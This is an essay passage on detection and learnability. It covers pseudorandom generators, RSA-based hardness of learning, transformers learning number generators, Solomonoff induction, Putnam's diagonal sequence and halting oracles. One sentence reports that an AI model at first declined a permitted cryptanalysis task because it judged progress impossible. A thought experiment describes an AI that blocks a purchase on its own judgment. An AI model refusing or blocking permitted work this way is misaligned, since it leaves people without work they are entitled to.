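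Contrary to the popular story, the NASA team noticed that its model had failed. Its mistake was to rely on incorrect readings from the South Pole when it tried to find out why. The team also found a way to map the ozone hole before it had a good model of it. The programmers extended the trend between the ozone profiles for 200 and 250 Dobson units to make profiles for lower totals. Balloon measurements later showed that these had the wrong shape in the lower stratosphere, so the exact values on the first map were inaccurate, but the overall pattern was right.

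The flags were essential because they kept the readings on file with a warning, so somebody could examine them later. A collision that the LHC's trigger rejects, by contrast, is lost. Silently deleting the low values would have hidden the problem, and silently raising them to 200 units would have made it much harder to see.

### Models of everything else

A defender of the modelling claim can reply that all these discoveries depended on models. Penzias and Wilson had a model of their antenna and the atmosphere. NASA's team had a model of normal ozone, and the CMS triggers use one of ordinary collisions. The burst search depends on knowing how often noise at two distant sites will agree by chance. Doboszewski and Elder, who argue that the first gravitational-wave detection did not need templates, accept that all measurement involves models.

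A burst search also assumes something about the signal, which strengthens the reply. In *Robust Bayesian detection of unmodelled bursts*, Searle, Sutton and colleagues (2007) show that several supposedly neutral ways of ranking bursts contain hidden biases about what the signals are like. The latest LIGO search trains its classifiers on artificial bursts lasting up to half a second. Even the agreement between detectors works as a predictive rule, since someone who knows the wave's direction and the Hanford recording can partly predict the Livingston recording.

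This is a fair point, but the model it describes is very general. "A brief wave that reaches both detectors" could come from a pair of black holes, an exploding star or something nobody has thought of, and physicists can't use that description to predict when the next wave will come. To work out the masses of two black holes from a wave, they need a detailed model of how black holes merge, and Doboszewski and Elder find no model-free alternative. This fits the earlier distinction between detecting a thing and identifying it.

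The modelling claim could mean that an agent needs some model to detect a thing, or that it needs a model of the thing itself. These cases support the weaker version and are strong evidence against the stronger one. An observer with no expectations about an antenna's temperature would have no reason to find 6.7 K strange, and the astronomers who measured cyanogen missed a real discrepancy because their expectation was wrong. An agent will also miss a signal that looks just like the background it expects. But the weaker version does not imply that an agent already has a model of whatever it detects, or that it will ever find one.

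LIGO's detectors often record *blip glitches*, very short bursts of noise that contain a wide range of frequencies. In the 2023–24 run there were about 1.2 an hour at Hanford and 0.9 at Livingston. Physicists recognise them by their shape and have known about them since at least 2015. They have looked for links to vibrations along the detectors' tubes, cosmic rays and changes in the surroundings, and have found that a small fraction coincide with computer timing errors. They do not know what causes the rest, most of which occur without any corresponding signal from the sensors that monitor the equipment.

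## Pseudorandom numbers and ciphers

Nobody knows whether a short rule would predict the next blip glitch. A short rule usually does exist for the "random" numbers that a computer uses to shuffle a playlist, because a program calculates them. The learners in this section may not have enough time to find the rule, even if they read every number correctly and have plenty of memory, unlike the learners that misjudged runs of even length because they had too little.

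### A generator with sixteen values

Start with the number 1. To get each new number, multiply the last one by 5, add 3, and keep only the remainder after dividing by 16. So 1 gives 8, and 8 gives 43, which leaves a remainder of 11. The full sequence is

1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6

and then it returns to 1. Every number from 0 to 15 appears once. A program that only counts how often each number occurs will give each one a probability of 1/16 and lose four bits on every prediction. Writing the numbers in binary, with four digits each, makes the pattern easier to see.

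| Binary digit | Its value in each of the 16 numbers | Repeats after |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0111011110001000 | 16 steps |
| Second | 0000111100001111 | 8 steps |
| Third | 0011001100110011 | 4 steps |
| Last | 1010101010101010 | 2 steps |

The last digit alternates because multiplying by 5 keeps odd numbers odd and even numbers even, and adding 3 then makes odd numbers even and even numbers odd.

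This is a *linear congruential generator*, which turns x into ax + c and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed modulus m. Someone who knows this and that m is 16 can find the rule from the first three numbers alone. Ignoring multiples of 16, a + c is 8 and 8a + c is 11, so 7a is 3. Only a = 5 satisfies this, so c is 3.

### Random to an efficient observer

A larger modulus makes the sequence longer, but if the modulus is a power of two and the sequence visits every number, the last binary digit still alternates. Cryptographers need generators without such weaknesses. A *cryptographic pseudorandom generator* stretches a short random seed into a much longer string that no efficient program can tell from coin flips. To test this, one gives a program either the generator's output or real coin flips and compares how often it answers "generated" in each case. In Finzi and colleagues' definition,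 the difference between these two rates must shrink faster than one divided by any fixed power of the seed's length as the seed gets longer.

The sixteen-value generator fails badly. A program that checks whether every fourth bit alternates outputs "generated" every time it is given the full sequence, but on average only once in 32,768 tries when it is given 64 coin flips.

In 1982 Andrew Yao showed that a generator passes every efficient test exactly when no efficient program can predict its next bit noticeably better than chance. A good predictor is also a good test, since one can check how often it is right. For the converse, suppose a test labels 60% of 100-bit outputs and 50% of coin-flip strings "generated". If the output's bits are replaced with coin flips one at a time, starting from the end, the rate falls by 10 percentage points over 100 replacements, so at least one replacement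 must lower it by 0.1 points or more. A predictor can use that drop to guess that bit slightly better than chance.

JAX, a machine-learning library, generates random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. Such a stream is not random to an observer with unlimited time. If the seed has 128 bits, the observer can try all 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸), keep the one that reproduces the stream so far, and predict every later bit.

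### Learning as code-breaking

*Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (Kearns and Valiant, 1994) uses ciphers to show that some simple functions are hard to learn. Its best-known example is RSA, a cipher that protects much of the internet. The owner of a key picks two prime numbers, say 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, together with an exponent, here 3. To send the owner the number 4, anyone can cube it and send the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 31. The owner uses the primes to work out another exponent, 7, and recovers the 4 by raising 31 to the 7th power and taking the remainder after dividing by 33. Real keys use primes about 300 digits long.

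An eavesdropper can make her own training data, because the encryption rule is public. She picks some numbers and encrypts them.

| Number she picks | Encrypted number | Original odd or even? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | Even |
| 4 | 31 | Even |
| 5 | 26 | Odd |
| 7 | 13 | Odd |

Her learning problem is to predict the last column from the middle one. Researchers had already proved that anyone who can do this even slightly better than chance can recover whole messages. An efficient program that learned from such examples would therefore break RSA.

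Kearns and Valiant point out that this is a fair problem, because a short rule for the last column exists: raise the encrypted number to the power 7, take the remainder and see whether it is odd. They contrast this with the one-time pad, a cipher in which the sender and receiver share a long table of random bits, so an eavesdropper has no short rule to find.

They then made the rule even simpler by adding to each example the results of squaring the encrypted number repeatedly. For 31, the list begins 31, 4, 16, where each entry is the remainder after dividing by 33. The eavesdropper could have worked out this list herself, but with it the owner can decrypt by multiplying a few entries. Here 31 × 4 × 16 is 1,984, which leaves a remainder of 4.

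A Boolean formula (an expression built from AND, OR and NOT) of moderate size can do this calculation, and so can a simplified neural network with a fixed number of layers. Kearns and Valiant conclude that an efficient program that could learn all such formulas or networks from examples would break RSA. They extend the result to finite automata, machines that read a string while moving between a limited number of internal states. The learner may state its hypothesis in any form it can evaluate efficiently, so its hypothesis class includes the right model, whereas the counting program failed because its class left out the right one.

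Finite automata become efficiently learnable when the learner can choose its own strings and ask whether the automaton accepts them, as Kearns and Valiant note. But Angluin and Kharitonov showed in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* that, under the same assumptions about ciphers, such questions do not make Boolean formulas or the simplified networks efficiently learnable.

### The unproved assumptions

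Kearns and Valiant proved a conditional result. An efficient learner for these classes would give an efficient way to reverse RSA, factor certain products of two primes, and recognise which remainders are squares. If even one of these problems is hard, no such learner exists, but nobody has proved that any of them is hard.

Cryptographic generators depend on a more general assumption, that *one-way functions* exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse for nearly all inputs. Goldreich and colleagues showed earlier that if such functions exist, no efficient learner can learn every function that a moderately sized circuit can compute.

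One-way functions cannot exist if P = NP, which means that any problem whose solutions a computer can check efficiently is also one it can solve efficiently. Whether P = NP was still an open question in late November 2026, according to Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026). Proving that P ≠ NP would not be enough to show that one-way functions exist, because the proof might show only that the worst cases are hard, and a cipher has to be hard to break in nearly every case.

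The assumption about factoring also stands, although factoring has become cheaper. In September 2026 an engineer factored a 260-digit number from an old RSA challenge, using computing worth about $414,000. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* notes that the method was already known and that 2,048-bit keys, which have 617 digits, remain far out of reach. Two months later, Google's AI system Cogentic improved the best proved limit on how long factoring takes, which dated from 1992. The new limit still grows faster than any fixed power of the number's length. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) adds that existing methods already seemed to achieve similar growth in practice.

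All this concerns ordinary computers. A large enough quantum computer could factor efficiently, so RSA would not limit a learner that had one. Cryptographers have therefore turned to problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by unreleased versions of its Claude models, that solves some lattice problems faster than earlier methods when the keys are extremely large but is much slower than existing attacks on keys of realistic size. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), the company said the result had lowered its long-term confidence in lattices with extra structure, while three companion papers had raised its confidence in lattices without it. The algorithm's running time is quasi-polynomial, according to Root.cz's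 *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*. It grows much more slowly than an exponential but eventually overtakes every fixed power, so the algorithm is still not efficient in the sense used here.

Even so, a cipher that no one has broken may still contain a pattern that someone can find. Experts had reviewed HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, for more than two years when Claude Mythos Preview, after 60 hours of work, found a symmetry in its lattice that they had missed. The same model also improved attacks on a weakened version of AES, the most common cipher for stored and transmitted data, by a factor of 200 to 800. It had at first declined to try because it judged further progress impossible (The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*). Neither attack affects a system in use, but they show that an agent's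 failure to find a pattern is weak evidence that no efficient agent could.

A scheme can also fail while the hard problem behind it stays hard. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) describes AI agents that found flaws in eight published constructions. In each case the flaw was in how the scheme was built on its underlying assumption, rather than in the assumption itself. One scheme, for example, was supposed to commit its user to a single secret message, but the user could open the commitment to reveal any message.

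### Transformers that learned number generators

Ordinary generators, built for speed instead of secrecy, are easier to learn. Tao, Doshi and colleagues (*(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, 2025) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on linear congruential generators. In the simpler experiments the modulus stayed the same, but the test sequences used values of the multiplier a and the increment c that the network had never seen, so it had to work out each new rule from the earlier numbers in the sequence.

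With a modulus of 2,048, a one-layer network could do this after training on 100,000 sequences. A two-layer network, trained on about a million combinations of a and c, reached 100% accuracy with a modulus of 2³², or about 4.3 billion. The length of the initial sequence it needed as input grew roughly as the fourth root of the modulus.

The researchers also examined how the single-layer network made its predictions. The network received each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate whether it was odd or how to write it in binary. During training, it still learned to represent odd and even numbers differently and to group numbers by their remainders after division by 4, 8 and so on. To predict the next number, it looked back the largest power-of-two number of steps that the sequence allowed and copied the final binary digits, which repeat over that distance. It then used other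 earlier numbers to work out the remaining digits.

The sixteen-value generator shows why this works. Eight places after 1 (0001 in binary) comes 9 (1001), and eight places after 8 (1000) comes 0 (0000). In both cases, only the first digit changes. The network's accuracy therefore jumped each time its position in the sequence reached a new power of two. When the researchers let it look back at only the position it relied on most, it could still copy the final digits but could no longer predict the others.

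If the modulus was also new, the network needed at least three layers, and the researchers succeeded only with moduli up to 2¹⁶, or 65,536. One part of the network estimated the modulus from the largest number so far in the sequence. When the researchers replaced that part's output with its output for a sequence with modulus 1,024, the network often predicted numbers below 1,024.

Programmers have long known that the final digits are weak. A *permuted congruential generator* uses the same rule but keeps the resulting numbers hidden, mixing the digits of each and outputting only some of them. NumPy, a widely used library for scientific computing, uses one by default. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) tested several types with 16-bit hidden numbers and 8-bit outputs. Networks trained on one type almost always predicted the next output correctly after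 seeing 128 outputs, and a network trained on all the types together was right more than 90% of the time after 512. They also tested an ordinary linear congruential generator that revealed only the first binary digit of each 16-bit number. By the 256th digit, a network predicted the next one with 95% accuracy.

Generators with larger moduli were much harder to learn. With a modulus of 2²⁰, a network trained from scratch was only 4% accurate after 75,000 training steps, but one that had first trained on a smaller modulus learned successfully. The largest modulus that Tao and Barkeshli tried was 2²², which took more than five billion numbers of training data. To reach 90% accuracy, the networks needed a number of outputs equal to about half the square root of the modulus, which is 128 for 2¹⁶ and 1,024 for 2²². NumPy's generator has a modulus of 2¹²⁸. If the same relationship held, a network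 would need about nine quintillion outputs to predict the next one with that accuracy.

Cryptographers can do far better. Bouillaguet and colleagues showed in 2020 how to recover the hidden number behind this kind of generator from 64 outputs, in at most 20,000 hours of processor time, if the attacker already knows the multiplier and the method of mixing. The generator's output is therefore not random in the cryptographer's sense, even though predicting it is far beyond the transformers in these experiments. *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) proves that transformers can express both linear congruential generators and the Mersenne Twister, another common generator, so the difficulty is not always that a transformer lacks the right model. As with the lookup program, training may still not find the right settings.

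### Information that an observer can use

In Claude Shannon's theory of information, an RSA message and its encrypted form contain the same information about everything else, because anyone with unlimited computing power can turn each into the other. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that depends on the observer. It starts with the set of predictive rules that the observer can use:

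usable information = lowest expected loss without the clue − lowest expected loss with the clue

If the bits alternate, for example, the clue could be the last bit. The counting program gets no usable information from it about the next bit, but a program that remembers the last bit gets one bit of usable information.

Now suppose the clue is an encrypted number, and the question is whether the original was odd. If RSA is secure, an efficient observer without the key has almost no usable information about the answer. Decrypting the number raises this to about one bit. In Shannon's theory, no calculation on a clue can increase its information about something else, but Xu and colleagues show that calculation can create *usable* information. Their measure can also differ by direction. An efficient observer can compute the encrypted number exactly from the original, but can get almost no usable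 information about the original from the encrypted number.

Finzi and colleagues prove a similar result for whole streams, using their two measures for an agent with limited time. Suppose a cryptographic generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. By Shannon's measure, the output contains only 256 bits of entropy, because the seed determines everything. But by their theorem, the time-bounded entropy, or noise, is very close to its maximum of a million bits for efficient observers. The epiplexity, or structure these observers can extract, stays close to a small constant however long the output is.

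The theorem holds even if the observer knows the generator's program and lacks only the seed. Including that program in a model would make the model longer without improving its predictions. The best model for an efficient observer is still "each bit is a 1 with probability 0.5", as it is for quantum bits.

### Bits without their structure

A learner reading such a stream observes every bit and can identify, store and repeat each one without error. The generator's program and the seed together form a short, exact and fast model, which can be in the learner's hypothesis class. Anyone with the seed can predict every bit, but an efficient learner without it has a prediction loss of about one bit on each, and more data does not help. If one-way functions exist, this refutes the learning claim for efficient learners. It also refutes step 5 of the argument from survival, that an agent can learn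 whatever it can model, unless "can model" already means that the agent can find the model.

One reply is that the learner observed the bits but not their structure. No efficient test can distinguish the stream from coin flips, so the learner has not detected the structure, and the learning claim applies only to what an agent has detected.

This is correct about the structure, and it makes the stream a fairly good example of the modelling claim, since the structure the learner fails to detect is the same structure it cannot model. But the learning claim still fails because it also covers the bits, and the learner never comes close to predicting them perfectly, as the right model does.

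The eavesdropper is a problem even for a narrower version of the learning claim, which says only that if an agent can detect a pattern, it can learn to predict with it. Yao's result gives this version some support, because any efficient test that separates a stream from coin flips leads to a predictor that does at least slightly better than chance. But the eavesdropper made the examples in her table using the public rule, so she knows exactly what pattern connects the last two columns. She can also check any suggested decryption by encrypting it again. Yet when she intercepts a new message, she cannot predict whether the original number was odd or even.

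The defender might answer that she inferred that there was a pattern rather than observing it. But Penzias and Wilson also inferred, by subtraction, that their antenna was picking up an extra 3.5 K. If that was an observation, it is hard to see why hers was not.

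## Sequences that defeat their predictor, and answers no program can compute

With unlimited time, the eavesdropper could factor the public number and read every message, so the learning claim might still hold for a learner with unlimited computing power. The strongest formal result supporting the claim is about such a learner, the idealised predictor in Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff described in 1964.

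### A mixture of every computable hypothesis

Solomonoff's predictor keeps a list of hypotheses about a stream of bits. Each hypothesis gives a probability for the next bit, and the list contains every hypothesis that a program can compute. The hypotheses start with weights that add up to no more than one. After every bit, the predictor multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability the hypothesis gave that bit, then rescales the weights. Its own prediction is the weighted average of the hypotheses' probabilities.

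Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains why this works. The probability that the mixture gives to a whole sequence is a sum with one term for each hypothesis, so it can't be smaller than any single term. Taking logarithms gives

mixture's total loss ≤ hypothesis's total loss − log₂(hypothesis's starting weight)

Demski and Garrabrant's ten-bit guarantee for a hypothesis with a weight of 1 in 1,024 is an example of this. Here the guarantee covers every computable hypothesis.

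Suppose a program generates the stream, and the hypothesis that predicts it perfectly starts with a weight of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. That hypothesis loses nothing, so the mixture loses at most 100 bits in total, even if the stream never ends. The mixture loses at least one bit each time it gives the actual next bit a probability of 0.5 or less, so this can happen at most 100 times.

If the source is probabilistic, Solomonoff's theorem limits the expected sum of the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities. The limit is half the natural logarithm of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 35. So the expected number of predictions that are off by 0.1 or more is below 3,500, however long the stream.

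These limits on error assume that some computable hypothesis is true, but the comparison of losses holds for every sequence. Sterkenburg likens it to Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, that induction will succeed if any method can. If any program can learn to predict a stream, Solomonoff's predictor can too, with a fixed amount of extra loss.

No program can run this predictor. A program would first have to list the hypotheses, but some candidates at some point compute forever without producing a probability, and no program can recognise all of these in advance. An argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that a cleverer design would not help.

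### Putnam's sequence

In a 1963 criticism of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal logic of induction, Putnam gave an argument that works against any computable predictor. At each step, a program runs the predictor and outputs whichever bit the predictor assigns the lower probability, or 1 if there is a tie.

The table applies this to a counting program that sets the probability that the next bit is a 1 to (number of 1s so far + 1) / (number of bits so far + 2).

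| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Next bit | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 1.32 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 10101 | 4/7 | 0 | 1.22 |

The sequence that defeats the counting program is alternating bits, which a program with one bit of memory soon predicts with almost no loss. But another sequence defeats that program. If the program uses the same formula but counts separately what has followed a 0 and what has followed a 1, the sequence that defeats it begins 11011001. Even a program that always gives a probability of 0.5 is defeated by the simplest sequence of all, 111111…

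For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence that defeats it by running the predictor and outputting the bit it rates less likely at each step. The predictor never gives the next bit a probability above 0.5, so its log loss is at least one bit per step. A different predictor with that program built in would get every bit right. Adding the program to the original predictor's hypotheses would produce a new predictor, which a new sequence would defeat in the same way.

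So each computable sequence has a program that learns it, but no single program learns them all. Similarly, every lock may have a key even if no key opens them all.

This refutes the learning claim for any agent that is a fixed program. The agent reads every bit correctly and an exact rule generates the sequence, but unlimited data and time don't help the agent learn it. Unlike the argument from ciphers, this one relies on no unproved assumption. Its weakness is that the sequence has to be built around the agent's own program, and few things in nature are built that way.

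### Two conditions that conflict

Sterkenburg presents Putnam's argument as a conflict between two conditions on a universal prediction method. The method should eventually succeed on every computable pattern, and it should itself be computable.

Solomonoff and Leonid Levin, who made the theory rigorous, tried to avoid this problem by relaxing the second condition. They added hypotheses that may stop producing output, so that a program could list them all. A program can then approximate the mixture's probability for any finite sequence with estimates that never fall. But a prediction is the ratio of two such probabilities, and its estimates can go up or down as both probability estimates rise. They eventually settle, but the user has no general way of knowing when they are close to the final value.

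Sterkenburg proves that this problem is unavoidable. Suppose the estimates of each prediction only ever rose. One could then write 1s until the estimated probability of another 1 exceeded one half, write a 0, and start again. This sequence would be computable, but the predictor would keep failing on it. Giving the predictor access to some uncomputable information doesn't help, because the argument then applies to all predictors with the same access.

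Some defenders of Solomonoff's predictor treat it as an ideal for real learners to approximate. Sterkenburg objects that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to it under some choice of programming language, so the ideal gives little guidance about which predictor to build. Any version a computer can run also loses the universality that made the original an ideal. He concludes that every real learner makes assumptions that suit some data and not others.

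### Patterns that disappear when people trade on them

Financial markets behave a little like Putnam's sequence. Suppose a share usually rises on Fridays. Traders who notice this buy on Thursday and sell on Friday, which raises Thursday's price and lowers Friday's. They continue until the remaining rise barely covers the cost of trading, so the pattern is learnable only until enough people have learned it and acted on it.

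A market only partly resembles Putnam's sequence, which always goes against the forecast, because a market that has absorbed a pattern just stops following it. A trader who then gives even odds on Friday's price may be predicting as well as possible. Trading, rather than prediction itself, removes the pattern, so someone who only watches, or trades in small amounts, can go on predicting it.

### A box that answers halting questions

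Putnam's sequence is computable, but other sequences follow an exact rule that no program can carry out. The standard example comes from the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. The proof resembles Putnam's. For any program meant to solve the problem, one can write a second program that runs the first on the second's own code and then does the opposite of what the first predicts.

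Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, imagines that aliens offer to sell humanity sealed boxes that solve the halting problem, answering one question an hour. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can and find no mistakes. But the artificial intelligence that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. It uses a version of Solomonoff's method that gives zero probability to such a box, so it attributes the correct answers to chance. Dai argues that people would eventually believe the aliens, so the formal method fails to capture what we mean by induction.

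The user of a box can only partly check its answers by running the program. If the box correctly answers "halts", she can confirm it by waiting for the program to stop. If that answer is wrong, the program keeps running, and she never finds out by waiting. If the box answers "never halts", seeing the program stop would refute it, but running the program can never confirm it.

Mathematical proof settles some of these cases. A program that only adds 1 forever obviously never halts. A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, a later post by Dai, points out that this is true of most very small programs, but that for some abstract machines with only six internal states, halting depends on notoriously hard mathematical problems.

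Finney (2005), in *Re: is induction unformalizable?*, wondered how strong the scientists' evidence could be. If they test the box on problems they have already solved, its success may show only that it has more computing power than they do. If they use problems whose answers they can check efficiently, an ordinary computer could also pass, provided P = NP and the aliens had found a fast enough method.

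For example, the box might run each program for 10¹⁰⁰ steps and answer "never halts" if the program had not stopped by then. Nobody could expose the box by running programs, but the user could catch it by asking about a program that counts to 10²⁰⁰ and stops, because she can prove that this program halts. A box with the same computing power and a good knowledge of mathematics would be much harder to catch.

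### Ten bits for 1,023 answers

At one question an hour, asking about 1,023 programs would take nearly 43 days. The user can get all the answers with ten questions if she is willing to wait afterwards.

The number of these programs that halt is between 0 and 1,023, which makes 1,024 possibilities, so ten bits are enough to specify it. To find the first bit, she writes a new program that runs all 1,023 side by side and stops once 512 of them have halted, and she asks the box whether this new program halts. Nine more questions of this kind narrow the count to a single number, say 600. She runs all the programs herself until 600 have halted, and then she knows that the other 423 never will.

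She cannot work out in advance how long this will take, and the method depends on the count being correct. If 601 programs halt, the extra one will eventually stop and reveal the mistake. If only 599 do, she will wait forever for another to halt.

The method also shows that the answers contain little information. Even for 1,048,575 programs, the count would need only 20 bits. Solomonoff and Levin's mixture includes a program that assumes 600 of the 1,023 programs halt, waits for them and prints all the answers. The mixture's total loss on the 1,023 answers is therefore at most about ten bits plus a fixed amount for the instructions. An ideal predictor would predict the box's answers to such a list with little loss, although no program can produce them all correctly for every list.

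### Whether the user has observed something uncomputable

The user has seen only a finite number of answers, and any finite list is computable because a program can contain it. Only the infinite list of answers to all possible questions is uncomputable. Her observations therefore can't prove that the box does something no program could, but no finite set of observations can prove a general law of physics either.

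She does have a useful rule, which is that the box's answers match what programs do. The rule doesn't predict the box's next answer, but once the box answers "halts", she expects the program to stop. The box's answers are like the free bits in the stream where every second bit copies the one before, and the programs' behaviour is like the copies. She has detected a connection between the box and the programs. But she hasn't shown that the box would be right about every program, so it is doubtful that she has identified what the box is.

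A defender of Solomonoff's predictor can say that it would do just as well. *Solomonoff induction still works if the universe is uncomputable*, a post on LessWrong, argues that our methods of reasoning need to be computable, but the universe doesn't. In the post's example, a human named Bob believes that an orb in space is emitting the digits of Chaitin's constant. This number is the probability that a randomly chosen program halts, and its digits look random to every program. Bob can't predict the digits any better than Alice, who uses Solomonoff's predictor. He can use them to predict which theorems mathematicians will prove, but any systematic method he uses is one of Alice's hypotheses, so his predictions can never beat hers by more than a fixed number of bits.

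The same reasoning suggests that the artificial intelligence in Dai's story misapplied its own method. A program can treat the box's answers as coin tosses and still use them to predict what other programs will do. Suppose the predictor initially gives this program a millionth of the weight it gives to one that also treats the other programs' behaviour as coin tosses. Each successful check doubles the first program's relative weight, so the two weights are about equal after 20 checks. After 30, the first is about a thousand times larger, and the predictor expects the box to be right from then on.

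One commenter on the post reasonably objected that a halting box seldom gives a definite prediction about the physical world, because the answer "halts" doesn't specify when the program will halt. The commenter thought two uncomputable devices, one of which helps to predict the other, would be a clearer example, and the poster agreed. Another commenter pointed out that if the universe contained uncomputable processes, we would have no separate reason to think that human reasoning was computable. Alice's own method is also uncomputable.

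The defender's reply also leaves part of Dai's complaint unanswered. Alice predicts as if the box were reliable, but she has no hypothesis that it solves the halting problem. In a later post, Dai asks whether a machine like this might do as well as any other agent without having what we would consider correct beliefs.

### Testing a theory without deriving its predictions

Kelly and Schulte (1995), in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, studied programs that judge whether a theory is true. A program *refutes a theory with certainty* if, whatever data arrive, it eventually rejects the theory when it is false and never rejects it when it is true. Kelly and Schulte prove that a program can do this without deriving each prediction and comparing it with the data. Some theories fix every observation in advance, and a program can refute them with certainty even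 though no program can derive their predictions.

For the halting box, the theory to test is that all its answers are correct. Whether a program can refute this theory with certainty depends on what the box outputs. Suppose first that it answers only "halts" or "never halts". Kelly and Schulte prove that when each observation has finitely many possible values, a program can refute a theory that predicts every observation with certainty only if those predictions are computable. The correct answers to the halting problem are not computable, so no program can refute this theory with certainty.

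A program can still achieve something weaker. Its verdict is "false" while it waits for a program that the box labeled as halting, changes briefly to "true" when that program stops, and returns to "false" while it waits for the next one. If a program that the box labeled as never halting stops, the verdict becomes "false" for good. Any mistake by the box therefore eventually makes the verdict permanently "false". If the box is always right, the verdict keeps changing forever. Kelly and Schulte prove that no program can settle on "true" exactly when the theory is true.

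Now suppose that whenever the box answers "halts", it also gives the number of steps. The user can detect a false "halts" by running the program for that many steps, and a false "never halts" by running it until it stops. Because every mistake can eventually be detected this way, another program can now refute the theory with certainty, although it still can't predict all the answers. Kelly and Schulte also use extra numbers to make answers checkable when they construct a theory whose predictions are far harder to derive than those about halting.

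The test works only because it allows for delay. A strict Bayesian must give a theory zero probability as soon as the data contradict it. If the box wrongly answered "never halts", a Bayesian program would have to recognise the mistake immediately, which would require solving the halting problem. *Algorithmic Scientific Inference Within Our Computable Expected Reality* (Case, 2011) describes the related theorem that learners can learn more if they may sometimes propose hypotheses that contradict data they already have.

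Kelly and Schulte's result is a good reason not to judge learners only by their predictions. The user can test a claim about every answer the box will ever give, while Alice's predictor has no hypothesis that expresses it. But the result doesn't support the learning claim, because testing a theory about the box is different from predicting its answers. Case would go further, since he thinks a scientific law must provide its predictions by an algorithm. He also doubts such boxes could exist. Designs for them typically involve infinitely many computational steps in a finite time, which would apparently take infinite energy.

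### Learning programs in the limit

In 1967 E. Mark Gold introduced a more lenient standard of success. A learner receives input-output pairs of an unknown function one at a time, and after each pair it guesses a program for the function. It *learns in the limit* if its guesses eventually settle on a correct program, even if it never detects that they have settled.

Gold proved that no algorithm can do this for all computable functions. The obvious method is to go through a list of all programs and keep the first one that fits the data. But suppose a program has matched the first 50 outputs and is still running on the next input. The learner may wait forever for it to finish, or may discard the right program by moving on.

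A time limit solves this problem. Case reports that Gold, Lenore Blum and Manuel Blum showed that a learner can learn every function that some program computes efficiently, meaning in polynomial time. The learner can go through pairs of a program and a time limit, dropping a pair when the program gives a wrong output or runs out of time. Putnam's argument doesn't rule this out. The learner is slower than the functions it learns, so the sequence that defeats it takes more than polynomial time to compute.

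Papazov and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, prove that the learner can do without this restriction if it has a rough upper limit on how long each computation took. They imagine a robot that types inputs into a terminal and times the answers with its own clock. The robot doesn't know how many steps it takes per second, but it can try each program with different conversion rates. The right program with a high enough rate will never fail, so the robot can learn any computable function, including those that give no answer for some inputs. Papazov and Flammarion also consider a learner that watches the steps of the computation, as a student watches a teacher solve an equation on a blackboard.

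So the same functions can be unlearnable for an agent that sees only the answers and learnable for one that also sees how long each answer took to compute. But they are learnable only in a weak sense, because the running time of Papazov and Flammarion's method grows faster than exponentially with the size of the program it must find. They also prove that no learner can always succeed with a polynomial-size set of examples, even if the functions are very fast to compute and the learner sees every visible step.

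### A learning problem that standard mathematics leaves open

*Learnability can be undecidable* (Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues, 2019) begins with a website choosing which advertisement to show. Each advertisement appeals to a certain group of people, and the goal is to pick the one whose group visits the site most often, using only a sample of past visitors.

They then consider an extreme version in which the visitors are points on the line from 0 to 1 and each advertisement appeals to a finite set of points. The learner sees a random sample and must choose a finite set that contains nearly all future visitors. In *On a learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (2017), Ben-David and colleagues prove that this is possible exactly when two players, Alice and Bob, can win a certain game. Alice receives a finite set of points and sends Bob some of them, up to a fixed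 maximum number. Bob must then name a finite set that contains all of Alice's points.

The game is easy with whole numbers. If Alice has 3, 17 and 42, she sends 42, and Bob names every whole number from 0 to 42. This strategy fails on the line, because there are infinitely many points between 0 and 0.42.

Whether another strategy works depends on how many points the line has. There are more of them than there are whole numbers, but the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) leave open how many more. Suppose the number of points is the smallest infinity larger than the number of whole numbers. Then the points can be ordered so that those before any given point can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Alice sends whichever of her points comes last in this order. Her other points are all on the numbered list of points before it, so she also sends the one with the highest number. Bob names the last point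 and every point on the list up to that number.

If the line has the next larger infinite number of points, Alice needs to send three, and so on. If the line has more points than any of these infinite numbers, no fixed number is enough for Alice to send, and the problem is unlearnable. The axioms allow either possibility, so they can neither prove nor refute that the problem is learnable.

Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, prefers to call such a problem *independent* of the axioms and to keep *undecidable* for questions that no program can answer. Each question to the halting box has a definite answer, even if no program can find it. In Ben-David and colleagues' problem, the axioms do not settle whether a learner exists, even though a learner may be any mathematical function from samples to sets, computable or not.

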